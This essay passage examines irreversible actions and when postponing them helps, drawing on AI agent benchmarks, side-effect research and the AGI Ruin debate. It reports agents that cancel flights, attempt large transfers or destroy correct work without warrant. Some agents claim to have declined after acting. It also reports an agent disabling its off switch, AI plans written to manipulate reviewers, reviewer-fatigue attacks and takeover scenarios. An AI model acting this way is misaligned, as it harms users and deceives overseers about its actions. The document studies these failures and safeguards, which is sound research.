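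Chaotic systems such as the weather also cause a problem, because a penalty that counts every physical change doesn't distinguish between plans. The problem might not show up in training, because a system with a simple model of the world would predict few side effects and act carefully, while a more capable one would predict that everything affects everything else. Counting only foreseeable effects would help with the weather, but it might also fail to penalize an agent that releases a poison without knowing whom it will hurt.

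The researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed another loophole. Suppose two AI systems have the same task, and each would do the whole job if the other did nothing. Each can then calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, although together they may change a great deal.

### Random goals and learned resets

*Attainable utility preservation* measures lost options by how well an agent can achieve various goals, instead of which states it can reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave an agent extra goals and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The extra goals can be random, because an action such as breaking a factory's equipment interferes with most goals anyone might have there. Five random goals were enough in the paper's grid worlds. The penalty covers gains as well as losses so that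 an agent doesn't benefit from disabling its off switch, but a version that looked only one step ahead disabled it anyway. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that using a single random goal could prevent many side effects in larger simulated worlds.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to undo a task as well as do it. Before each action, the agent estimates its chance of returning to the starting situation afterwards. If the chance is too low, it abandons the action and returns to the start. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold led to 78% fewer occasions when a person would have had to intervene, and learning took no longer. In a simulation of a robot running near a cliff, the method reduced interventions about tenfold. The agent still made some irreversible mistakes early on, before its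 estimates were accurate, so this kind of learning is unsuitable for a step that must not go wrong even once.

Later work used the same idea in different ways. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. In grid worlds, this worked better than penalising irreversible actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five goals in strict order and puts a version of attainable utility preservation fourth, just above the task. The agent therefore can't give up caution to perform the task better, whereas adding the two together with a weight such as β would allow this.

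An agent may not avoid irreversible actions just because it knows that people may change their minds. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, tested this in tiny simulated games in which a robot helps a person whose goal moves. When the person acted randomly or only approximately well, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took any when the person acted optimally, but real people don't act that way.

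None of these methods can easily be applied to the language models that now write plans. Exact relative reachability, for example, requires comparing all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small environments. Developers of language models instead rely mainly on training, written instructions and external checks.

### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and banking. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflicting record, so that the agent should go ahead with one but decline or ask a question in the other. A pair counts as correct only if the agent handles both tasks properly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

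Among 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have, but correctly declined in only 59.1% of the others. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more reliably than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at declining, so more capable models are not always more restrained. Newer models have come out since this test.

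About half the tasks asked the agent to change something, and the rest asked only for information. An agent that considered the risk of lasting effects should decline more reliably in the first group. But the models declined correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that didn't. This is only indirect evidence about irreversibility, because many changes, such as renaming a file, are easy to undo.

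In 2.6% of the runs where they should have declined, agents took the critical action and then told the user they had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs that involved a change. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

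Checking before acting would have prevented some of these failures, but probably a minority. The agent saw the evidence and went ahead anyway in 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged partway through.

### When the agent can undo the action

An agent has less reason to hold back from an action it can reverse. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard under which an agent may act on an assumption if its tools have confirmed it, if the user has settled the matter, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action is still reversible.

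The main experiment tested an irreversible action. In a typical task, a user asked an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. The researchers varied what the search tool returned and counted how often the agent cancelled one without asking. The table gives averages over 16 such tasks. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

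| What the search returned | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful. Whenever the search mentioned a second record, they looked it up and then didn't act. They still acted when nothing indicated a second record, but no model could have done better in those cases without asking every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, it can't be more cautious in one than in the other before it asks a question. The people who design the search tool have to fix this problem.

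In a smaller test, the researchers told 13 of the earlier models that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Models that had previously held back acted more often. This would have been reasonable if they had also told the user about the second record, but 11 of the 12 models that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who wasn't told might not learn of the mistake until it was too late to restore the record. The test did not include the newest models, so it doesn't show whether they would tell the user more often.

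### Damage after a false accusation

An agent may also destroy correct work because someone wrongly blames it for a problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks. Each began with correct work, followed by a false accusation that the agent could neither confirm nor refute with the information it had. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

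Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate setting would take the site off its secure connection, but removed it anyway. Weaker models usually accepted that the work was at fault and then made the change, whereas stronger ones more often did damage after citing the evidence that the work was correct.

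Mao and colleagues then tested three protections with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without protection, the two models damaged correct work in an average of 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any deletion or reversal reduced this to 13.2%. An automatic gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again reduced it to 11.9%. A gate that activated only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

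The accusations in these tasks were always false, so a gate that blocked every change would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how often the gates would stop an agent from fixing a real mistake. Some of the damage was reversible, since an administrator could restore the certificate setting, although the site would be without its secure connection until then.

### Why agents carry on

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame the way developers train and test agents. People who rate responses during training tend to prefer confident answers and finished tasks. Many tests reward only completion, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked it. In some tests, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, the same as one that leaks a user's credit card details.

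One proposed check blocks an agent's next action if the agent lacks necessary information, can't confirm the current situation or doesn't have permission. In 144 scenarios, versions of this check blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and scored 75–92% for usability on authorised tasks. The check's strictness can be adjusted, but a stricter check makes the agent less useful.

Training can also teach an agent to ask before taking an irreversible step, but the habit may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models in a simulated office where they had to get confirmation before deleting anything or sending an email. One model's success rate on familiar kinds of task rose from 53% to 99%. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the trained models often did not ask for confirmation. They had memorised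 which tool names required it without learning what those tools had in common, so a model that asks on familiar tasks may not be recognising irreversible steps. Labelling each tool's effects in its description helped only a little.

### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* describes a gate that looks for a way to undo an action before an agent takes it. An expert first records which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes an action, the gate searches these records for a sequence that would undo it, and checks some of the conditions against the current situation. Each step in the sequence has a score from 0 to 1, which is lower for partial compensation and 0 for an irreversible effect. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

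Suppose undoing a change to a booking takes one step that scores 0.95 and another that scores 0.6 because of a fee. The overall score is 0.6. The gate blocks anything below 0.8, so it would block the change even if the customer had agreed to pay the fee. The score measures only whether recovery seems possible, not whether the user wants the action.

This limitation may explain the mixed results. Six models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and the gate improved average scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With the gate, four models did better at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Five did worse at the shop, and the strongest model did worse at all three businesses. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented. When the gate blocks an action, it also returns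 a fixed refusal rather than suggesting an alternative.

### What developers report and what they ask for

Developers' own tests suggest recent progress. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. In another OpenAI test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measures whether a model stays within its permissions, not whether it avoids irreversible steps. An agent with full permission can still delete the wrong database.

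Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 behaved better than most earlier Claude models but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Such results are useful for comparing a company's own models, but harder to compare between companies because they use different tests.

The companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to use "special caution about potentially destructive actions", because the moment before such an action is usually the best time to pause for confirmation. It also encourages Claude to work in ways that people can reverse, so that it doesn't always have to wait for an answer. OpenAI's Model Spec says models should limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and look for "easily reversible" approaches. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE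 Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules.

For the island plan, Anthropic's rules would have the AI system stop and ask before the release. OpenAI's would also have it look for a substitute, such as the self-limiting strain. Microsoft's would have it give up on the release if it could proceed only by evading an approval. However, a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's preference for reversible approaches did not keep GPT-5.6 Sol from removing the certificate setting.

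### Would an AI system propose a better plan?

The grid world with the box tests this ability on a small scale, because the agent has to find another route to the same goal. None of the tests of language models described above measures it. *AgentAbstain* scores an agent only on whether it took the critical action and what it told the user, although a good agent would check for available seats before cancelling a flight. In the tests with false accusations, the best plan is to change nothing. The newest models' restraint is therefore weak evidence about how they would plan the ministry's campaign.

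To test this directly, researchers could give a model a goal, tell it which steps depend on which others, and ask for a plan. They would then count the irreversible steps and measure how much earlier each one came than necessary. By this measure, a model that moved publication and draining from fourth and fifth in the island plan to sixth and seventh would do better than the original system, and one that replaced the draining with larvae-killing bacteria would do better still. The plan would also have to achieve the goal, or a model could get a perfect score by proposing nothing. Running each task with and without a request to avoid irreversible steps would show whether a model was unable to find the safer plan or just didn't look for it.

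## What does postponing cost?

A model could do well on such a test and still propose a bad plan, because the test doesn't measure what happens while people wait. Postponing a step can have five drawbacks. The step's benefits arrive later, the opportunity may disappear, the delay may itself do permanent damage, a commitment may lose its value if people can take it back, and every extra decision takes some of the reviewers' attention.

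### Harm that continues during the wait

Waiting for approvals added only about six seconds to a task in tests of Cordon, but such interruptions add up over many tasks. Anthropic reports that business users who let an automated check approve their coding agent's actions complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, although the most productive developers may have adopted the feature first.

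Delay does far more damage when the step would stop an ongoing harm. If a measure would prevent N cases of a disease a year, a delay of k years means kN more cases. Starting later doesn't undo those cases, even if the measure then works forever.

In 2001 South Africa's government limited nevirapine to two public pilot sites in each province. The drug roughly halves the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth, but the government wanted to learn more about its safety and about running such a programme before extending it. About 70,000 babies a year were acquiring HIV from their mothers. In July 2002 the country's Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restriction. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that 35,000 babies acquired HIV between 2000 and 2005 because the government had not offered timely prevention. There was little reason to wait, since regulators had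 already approved the drug and doctors could have stopped prescribing it at any time if problems had appeared.

### Someone else may act first

Keeping a software flaw secret until a repair is ready, commonly for up to 90 days, works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%.

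AI tools seem to have made it much more common for different people to find the same security flaw. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that people now report perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, described independent groups reporting the same flaw before the agreed publication date. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a man who reported that an online shop let customers check out without paying, and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. These are impressions and an anecdote, but they may understate how often this happens because they leave out anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it.

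The wait for a repair has not shortened to match. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Publishing before a repair is ready isn't clearly better, though. Bagnall points out that language models also make it easier to turn a repair or an announcement into an attack. Faster repair would reduce the risks of both waiting and publishing early, and it seems possible in some cases. The Chrome browser team took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws that outsiders had found with AI.

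### When waiting is irreversible too

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider decisions in which the irreversible mistake is failing to act. In their example, pollution feeds algae in a lake. If a town treats its sewage early enough, the trout eventually recover. If it waits too long, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may not return even when the water is clean again. Because the town can stop treatment if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but can't bring back trout that have gone for good, the usual argument for keeping options open favours acting now.

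But the town can't recover what it spent on the treatment plant. Economists call such spending sunk, and it is a reason to wait until the town knows that it needs the plant. In the 1990s, economists debated which of two irreversibilities matters more for climate policy: greenhouse gases accumulate for centuries, and power companies can't recover what they spend on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between the two. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, the faster people expect to learn, the less they should emit now, provided that none of the spending is sunk. If some of it is sunk, expecting to learn faster can be a reason to emit either more or less now.

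The accumulation of greenhouse gases doesn't always strengthen the case for early action. If bad news arrives, people can respond by emitting less. They will regret that their earlier emissions can't be undone only if too much gas would remain in the air even after they stopped emitting altogether. According to its summary, the 2003 paper *Option values and the timing of climate policy* finds that irreversible warming adds value to early action as long as there is some chance that stopping emissions would not be enough.

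Which side wins also depends on what people are uncertain about. In Pindyck's basic model, each unit of pollution does the same damage as the last, but nobody knows how the cost of that damage will change. The government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions permanently. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would recommend acting once the damage reaches a certain level. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1). If the cost of damage has no upward or downward trend,

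γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the annual discount rate and σ measures how much the cost fluctuates in a year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice as high as the ordinary comparison requires. With σ at 10%, the damage has to be only about 1.4 times as high.

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reached a different result because they assumed that the amount of pollution was uncertain and that damage rose faster than the amount. For example, if damage equals the square of the amount, a known amount of 10 does damage of 100, but an even chance of 5 or 15 gives an expected damage of 125. Greater uncertainty thus raises the expected damage, while the cost of cutting emissions stays the same. If the uncertainty is large enough, the government should cut emissions at once.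 If it is small, either irreversibility can dominate, and a cut that costs little compared with the damage it prevents is worth making immediately.

Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that for most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. Sunk investment can't explain this, because their model leaves it out. Their result is an example of Epstein's point that expecting to learn more can favour a larger irreversible step. These models are too simple to settle climate policy, and Saphores and Carr acknowledge that theirs ignores new technology.

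Uncertainty about how far the disease will spread gives the ministry a reason to hurry if a large outbreak would do disproportionate damage, for instance by overwhelming the island's hospital. But a vaccine might soon make the release unnecessary, which is a reason to wait.

### Commitments that work because they are binding

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled an idea from his student days, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose the ministry would pay up to 100 million for the strain and the supplier would accept anything above 60 million, so they could agree on any price in between. If the island's parliament forbids the ministry to pay more than 65 million, the supplier can take 65 million or lose the sale. If the minister could waive the limit, the supplier would hold out for a waiver. But the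 supplier might bind itself too, say to a minimum of 80 million, and then there would be no sale.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself in advance. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this will build. The government ends up with the houses and the cost of the defences, though it made no mistake at any stage. If it had been unable to change its mind, people would have built elsewhere.

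A break clause can undermine a contract in the same way. The earlier calculation of what the clause is worth to the ministry left out how the supplier would respond. Suppose the supplier has to spend 60 million on a breeding facility that it can't use for anything else, and earns 5 million a year above its running costs. Over twenty years it earns 100 million, a profit of 40 million. But if the ministry uses a break clause to leave after three years, paying a fee of 10 million, the supplier receives only 25 million and loses 35 million.

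The ministry can cause this loss without leaving. After three years it can threaten to leave unless the supplier lowers its price, and the supplier will do better to accept any offer that earns it more than 10 million over the remaining seventeen years, or about 0.6 million a year. A supplier that foresees this will refuse to build the facility under a contract that lets the ministry leave, or will demand the money in advance.

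An exit fee equal to the supplier's unrecovered investment would avoid the problem. It would be 45 million after three years, 30 million after six and nothing after twelve. The ministry could still leave, but it couldn't use the threat of leaving to take the supplier's investment. For some commitments, a fee is no substitute. The members who kept the old Ethereum rules wanted a record that nobody could change, and compensation would not have given them one.

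### Reviewers run out of attention

Postponing a step often means somebody must approve it later. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, and *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a similar change over months of real work. The study covers 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

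Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Longer waits and fewer comments together suggest that the reviewers were overloaded, though some of the extra approvals may have been justified.

If an agent asks for permission too often, users may stop it from asking at all. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

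Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. With each further request, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the 64% that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, counting those that nobody reviewed. An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by hiding one harmful action among fifty routine ones. This worked 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that extra review can backfire, but not how soon.

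The obvious response is to require approval only for the steps that matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending reviewers only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent, and rules that users wrote in advance stopped fewer unauthorised actions than approving each action did. A single check at the end, like Cordon's, may not suit people either, since the 48 participants in another experiment the paper cites preferred to confirm at intermediate points. Based on their own interviews and survey of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show more clearly whether an action is reversible.

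### How many cases make a two-year wait too long?

Suppose the ministry's strain would prevent N cases of disease a year for the next twenty years, but has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the ministry considers that harm as bad as 30,000 cases. Two years of research would detect half of all harmful strains and would never flag a harmless one. If the research detected harm, the ministry would release the self-limiting strain instead. For simplicity, assume that strain would prevent just as many cases.

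Waiting avoids harm equivalent to 0.2 × 0.5 × 30,000 = 3,000 cases on average, but it results in 2N additional cases, so it is worthwhile if N is less than 1,500. With 1,000 cases a year, waiting is better by the equivalent of 1,000 cases, and with 2,000 a year, it is worse by the same amount. These figures are invented, and the 30,000 is a value judgement that others might not share. If the ministry doubled it, the break-even number would double.

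The other costs of delay also change the break-even number. Each row of the table below makes one change to this example.

| Change to the example | Wait if cases a year are below | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | Islanders who fall ill during the wait |
| Bed nets prevent half the cases during the wait | 3,000 | The ministry, which buys the nets, and islanders who still fall ill |
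| 5% chance that a donor withdraws during the wait and ends the programme | About 1,090 | Islanders, for the full twenty years |
| 5% chance that the disease settles on a second island during the wait, with 500 cases a year for 18 years | 1,275 | The second island |
| The supplier won't build its facility until the ministry is bound to buy, which adds a third year | 1,000 | Islanders, or the ministry if it pays for the facility in advance |
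| Overloaded reviewers detect 30% of harmful strains instead of 50% | 900 | Anyone harmed by a strain that the reviewers miss |

Bed nets make the largest difference, and people can stop using them at any time. Before deciding how long to wait, the ministry should therefore find out how much of the harm reversible measures could prevent in the meantime.

The officials who decide bear few of these losses themselves. If one case in 300 is fatal, a two-year wait at 1,500 cases a year means ten deaths, but nobody can say which ten people an earlier release would have saved. If the release went wrong, everyone would know who had approved it. Officials who want to avoid blame may therefore wait even when N is far above the break-even number.

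They may also act too soon if other people would bear the harm. Suppose half the harm from a bad strain would fall on neighbouring countries. A ministry that counted only its own islanders would put the harm at 15,000 cases and stop waiting at 750 cases a year. Between 750 and 1,500 cases a year, it would release the strain even though waiting would be better for the whole region.

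## When does postponing an irreversible step not help?

The ministry had a reason to wait two years because research would detect half of all harmful strains. If research detected none of them, waiting would gain nothing, however bad the harm, and would still allow 2N cases. Some AI safety researchers think that people who review the plans of a very capable AI system would be in this position, because they would learn nothing more by postponing the irreversible step.

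### An argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A plan worth asking a very capable AI system for relies on knowledge that its reviewers lack.
2. The reviewers therefore can't foresee its effects by reading it.
3. The earlier, reversible steps don't reveal the effects of the irreversible one.
4. The plan's benefit comes from the irreversible step, so the reviewers can't drop that step and still reach the goal.

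If all four are true, the reviewers will know no more about the irreversible step when they reach it than they did at the start. They can risk taking the step now, risk taking it later, or give up the goal.

The core of the argument is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also proposed abortable plans, expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 30 is about a "pivotal act", his term for a task big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. He thinks people don't know how to do this, so an AI system would have to find a series of actions that works because of facts they don't know. Without knowing those facts, people couldn't work out what else the actions would do. He argues that if people could foresee every effect of a plan, the system that wrote it would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. Elsewhere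 in the list, he says that someone in the thirteenth century who was shown a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold.

In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky gave an example that fits all four premises, in which an AI system designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt the chips that AI runs on. He meant it to show how much power a pivotal act would need, not as a proposal. Nobody knows how to build such machines, and nobody could check the megabytes of instructions for assembling them. A test in a sealed chamber might not show how they would behave outdoors, and the chips would melt only after the release.

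An AI system can propose a harmful plan without aiming to do harm. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, considers a system that only writes plans, and a user who asks it how to cure cancer. Most plans that would work involve acquiring money, equipment and influence, which help with almost any difficult goal, and most ways of acquiring them are bad for people. A search that selects plans only for success is therefore likely to return a harmful one. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, similarly argued in 2023 that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some technological feat far beyond human ability, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

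Language models learn from what people have written, so they don't pick plans at random. Bensinger answers that a system could become good at imitating people without thinking as they do. Ngo objected that the same reasoning is clearly wrong when applied to a request to win a game of chess, so its supporters need to say how difficult a task must be before the danger begins. He guessed that the reasoning also fails for a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A proof produced with AI in November 2026 supports his guess, although a planner has little use for money or influence when solving a mathematical problem.

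Wentworth's argument also suggests that good plans are rare, but rarity is a serious obstacle only if reviewers can't tell which plans are better. If one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to check, a reviewer who only accepts or rejects plans can expect to spend more than 100,000 years finding a good one. But reviewers can also rank plans, and the search can then move towards the better ones.

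### Does a useful plan need knowledge that people lack?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks AI systems might understand much the same things as people, only slightly better, or might understand less but work much faster. He also denies that anyone needs a pivotal act, because AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as speeding up safety research. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects comments from eight researchers, one of whom suggested using AI to help people write better regulations. Officials can read a draft regulation without knowing any new science.

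Yudkowsky usually answers that if ordinary knowledge were enough, people could start today. When Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, mentioned that AI could help with literature reviews, Yudkowsky replied that if this could save the world, someone should already be spending $50 million on it. But people often know how to do something and lack the staff to do it, so an AI system that supplied the labour could be useful without relying on knowledge its reviewers don't have.

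The island plan relies mostly on familiar knowledge. Biologists understand how a gene drive spreads, and lawyers understand contracts. Nobody, including the AI system, knows exactly what the strain would do in the wild, but ordinary research can reduce that uncertainty.

### Can people check a plan they could not have written?

Postponing an irreversible step may not help if the AI system writes its plan to influence the people reading it. Ngo thought training could largely prevent this. He distinguished between a system that works out which plan would achieve a goal and one that chooses its words to achieve goals of its own. He suggested that a system might spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design self-copying machines. He also argued that the danger would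 remain even if the system did exactly what it was asked, because a plan powerful enough to reach a very difficult goal can have disastrous effects that nobody thought to rule out.

Shah took a position between them, arguing that a plan people have to carry out can cause a catastrophe only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it leads. Separating planning from execution therefore means a system must be more capable to be dangerous, even if it doesn't remove the danger. Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, later told Wiblin in an interview that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will have catastrophically wrong goals by default. He still considered the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

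This reply holds for systems that can't outwit careful readers, but even an honest system may not give reviewers the information they need. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth imagines asking a language model for a cheap fusion generator he could build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it online. He never asks whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, so the model's answers never mention that they could. A better system might make sure that users understand the consequences of a design before providing it. That would have helped here, but it wouldn't protect users from consequences the system hadn't predicted.

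Christiano objects more generally that in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so people could be confident in a result they had not found themselves. Fortnow adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

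A proof checker needs a precise statement of what the proof has to establish, and "This strain will do no harm on the island" is not precise enough. Someone could write a formal version, but it would need assumptions about every species the mosquitoes affect. A program could check whether the conclusion followed from those assumptions, but not whether they were true. The lunar rover's safety theorem, which holds for any planner, has the same limit because it relies on a correct map and correct measurements. A proof checker also cannot predict what people will do with a result.

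The DeepMind researchers made a similar distinction. One rejected Yudkowsky's item 30 because checking is easier than producing. But both who commented on item 29 at least mostly agreed that people can't judge a plan's consequences from the plan alone, since those depend on a world nobody fully understands. One of them suggested judging the reasoning instead. The ministry could ask why the AI system predicts that the gene will stay on the island, and check each part of the answer. This works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the plan.

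In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that checking is hard even for household goods. He expects that if he thoroughly researched almost anything in his home, from the refrigerator to his flip-flops, he would find a fault that he would have paid to avoid but missed in the shop because he didn't know what to look for. One reader replied that he mostly discovers advantages when he learns more about popular products. Neither had counted examples, and they may be thinking of different kinds of question, since a buyer can measure how cold a refrigerator gets but may never think to ask how loud it will be in five years.

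People can check many claims that they couldn't have worked out themselves, as long as they know which claims matter, but reading a plan doesn't let them rule out effects they haven't thought of.

### What the reversible steps can reveal

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI systems, but thinks that some problems will appear only in systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Christiano agrees that the first use of such a system has to go right, but thinks people can learn a lot beforehand by creating small versions of the problems on purpose and seeing which solutions work.

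Whether trials help depends on why the harm is hard to see. Suppose a strain would cause harm in one trial in a hundred. The chance of seeing no harm is 74% with 30 caged trials, but only 5% with 300, so the ministry can detect a rare harm by running more trials. But if the harm appears only after the gene has spread through a whole population, no number of caged trials will reveal it.

A simulation can cover a whole island and many years, but it includes only the mechanisms somebody put into it. If a plan relies on a mechanism the reviewers don't know about, they can't write the simulation themselves. If the AI system writes it, they have to check the simulation as well as the plan. They can at least test it against past events, such as the spread of rabbit calicivirus across Australia. Passing would make the simulation more credible for similar cases, but not for a mechanism nobody has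 seen at work.

Early steps can reveal effects that appear quickly and on a small scale, but not those that depend on the irreversible step being widespread or permanent. Even when early steps can't reveal an effect, reviewers may learn something from outside the plan while they wait. The simpler proofs that Fortnow describes suggest that researchers understood OpenAI's refutation within days. If people come to understand an AI system's plans in the same way, postponing a step may be worth it even though the earlier steps revealed nothing about it.

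The argument therefore also has to assume that nothing useful will be learned elsewhere in time. Yudkowsky has a reason to assume this, because he thinks five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. That would make waiting dangerous as well as unhelpful. The ministry doesn't face such a race, so it can wait for other people's research.

### Can the goal do without the irreversible step?

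The argument fails when there is a good substitute, even if reviewers can foresee nothing, because nobody has to take the irreversible step. If the self-limiting strain had a bad effect that nobody predicted, the ministry could stop releasing it.

Yudkowsky objects that safe substitutes achieve too little. In MIRI's list, he remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one won't prevent someone else from building a dangerous AI system. His objection is fair when a substitute doesn't reach the goal, but it is weaker if several modest measures together would be enough, as Christiano expects.

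The irreversible step is hardest to replace when permanence is the goal. If the ministry wants malaria never to return, a treatment that wears off is not enough. But people can also reach a permanent result gradually, without any single step relying on effects they have never seen. Smallpox disappeared from one country after another until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Health workers could see how vaccination had worked in one country before they relied on it in the next, and they could have changed their methods at any time.

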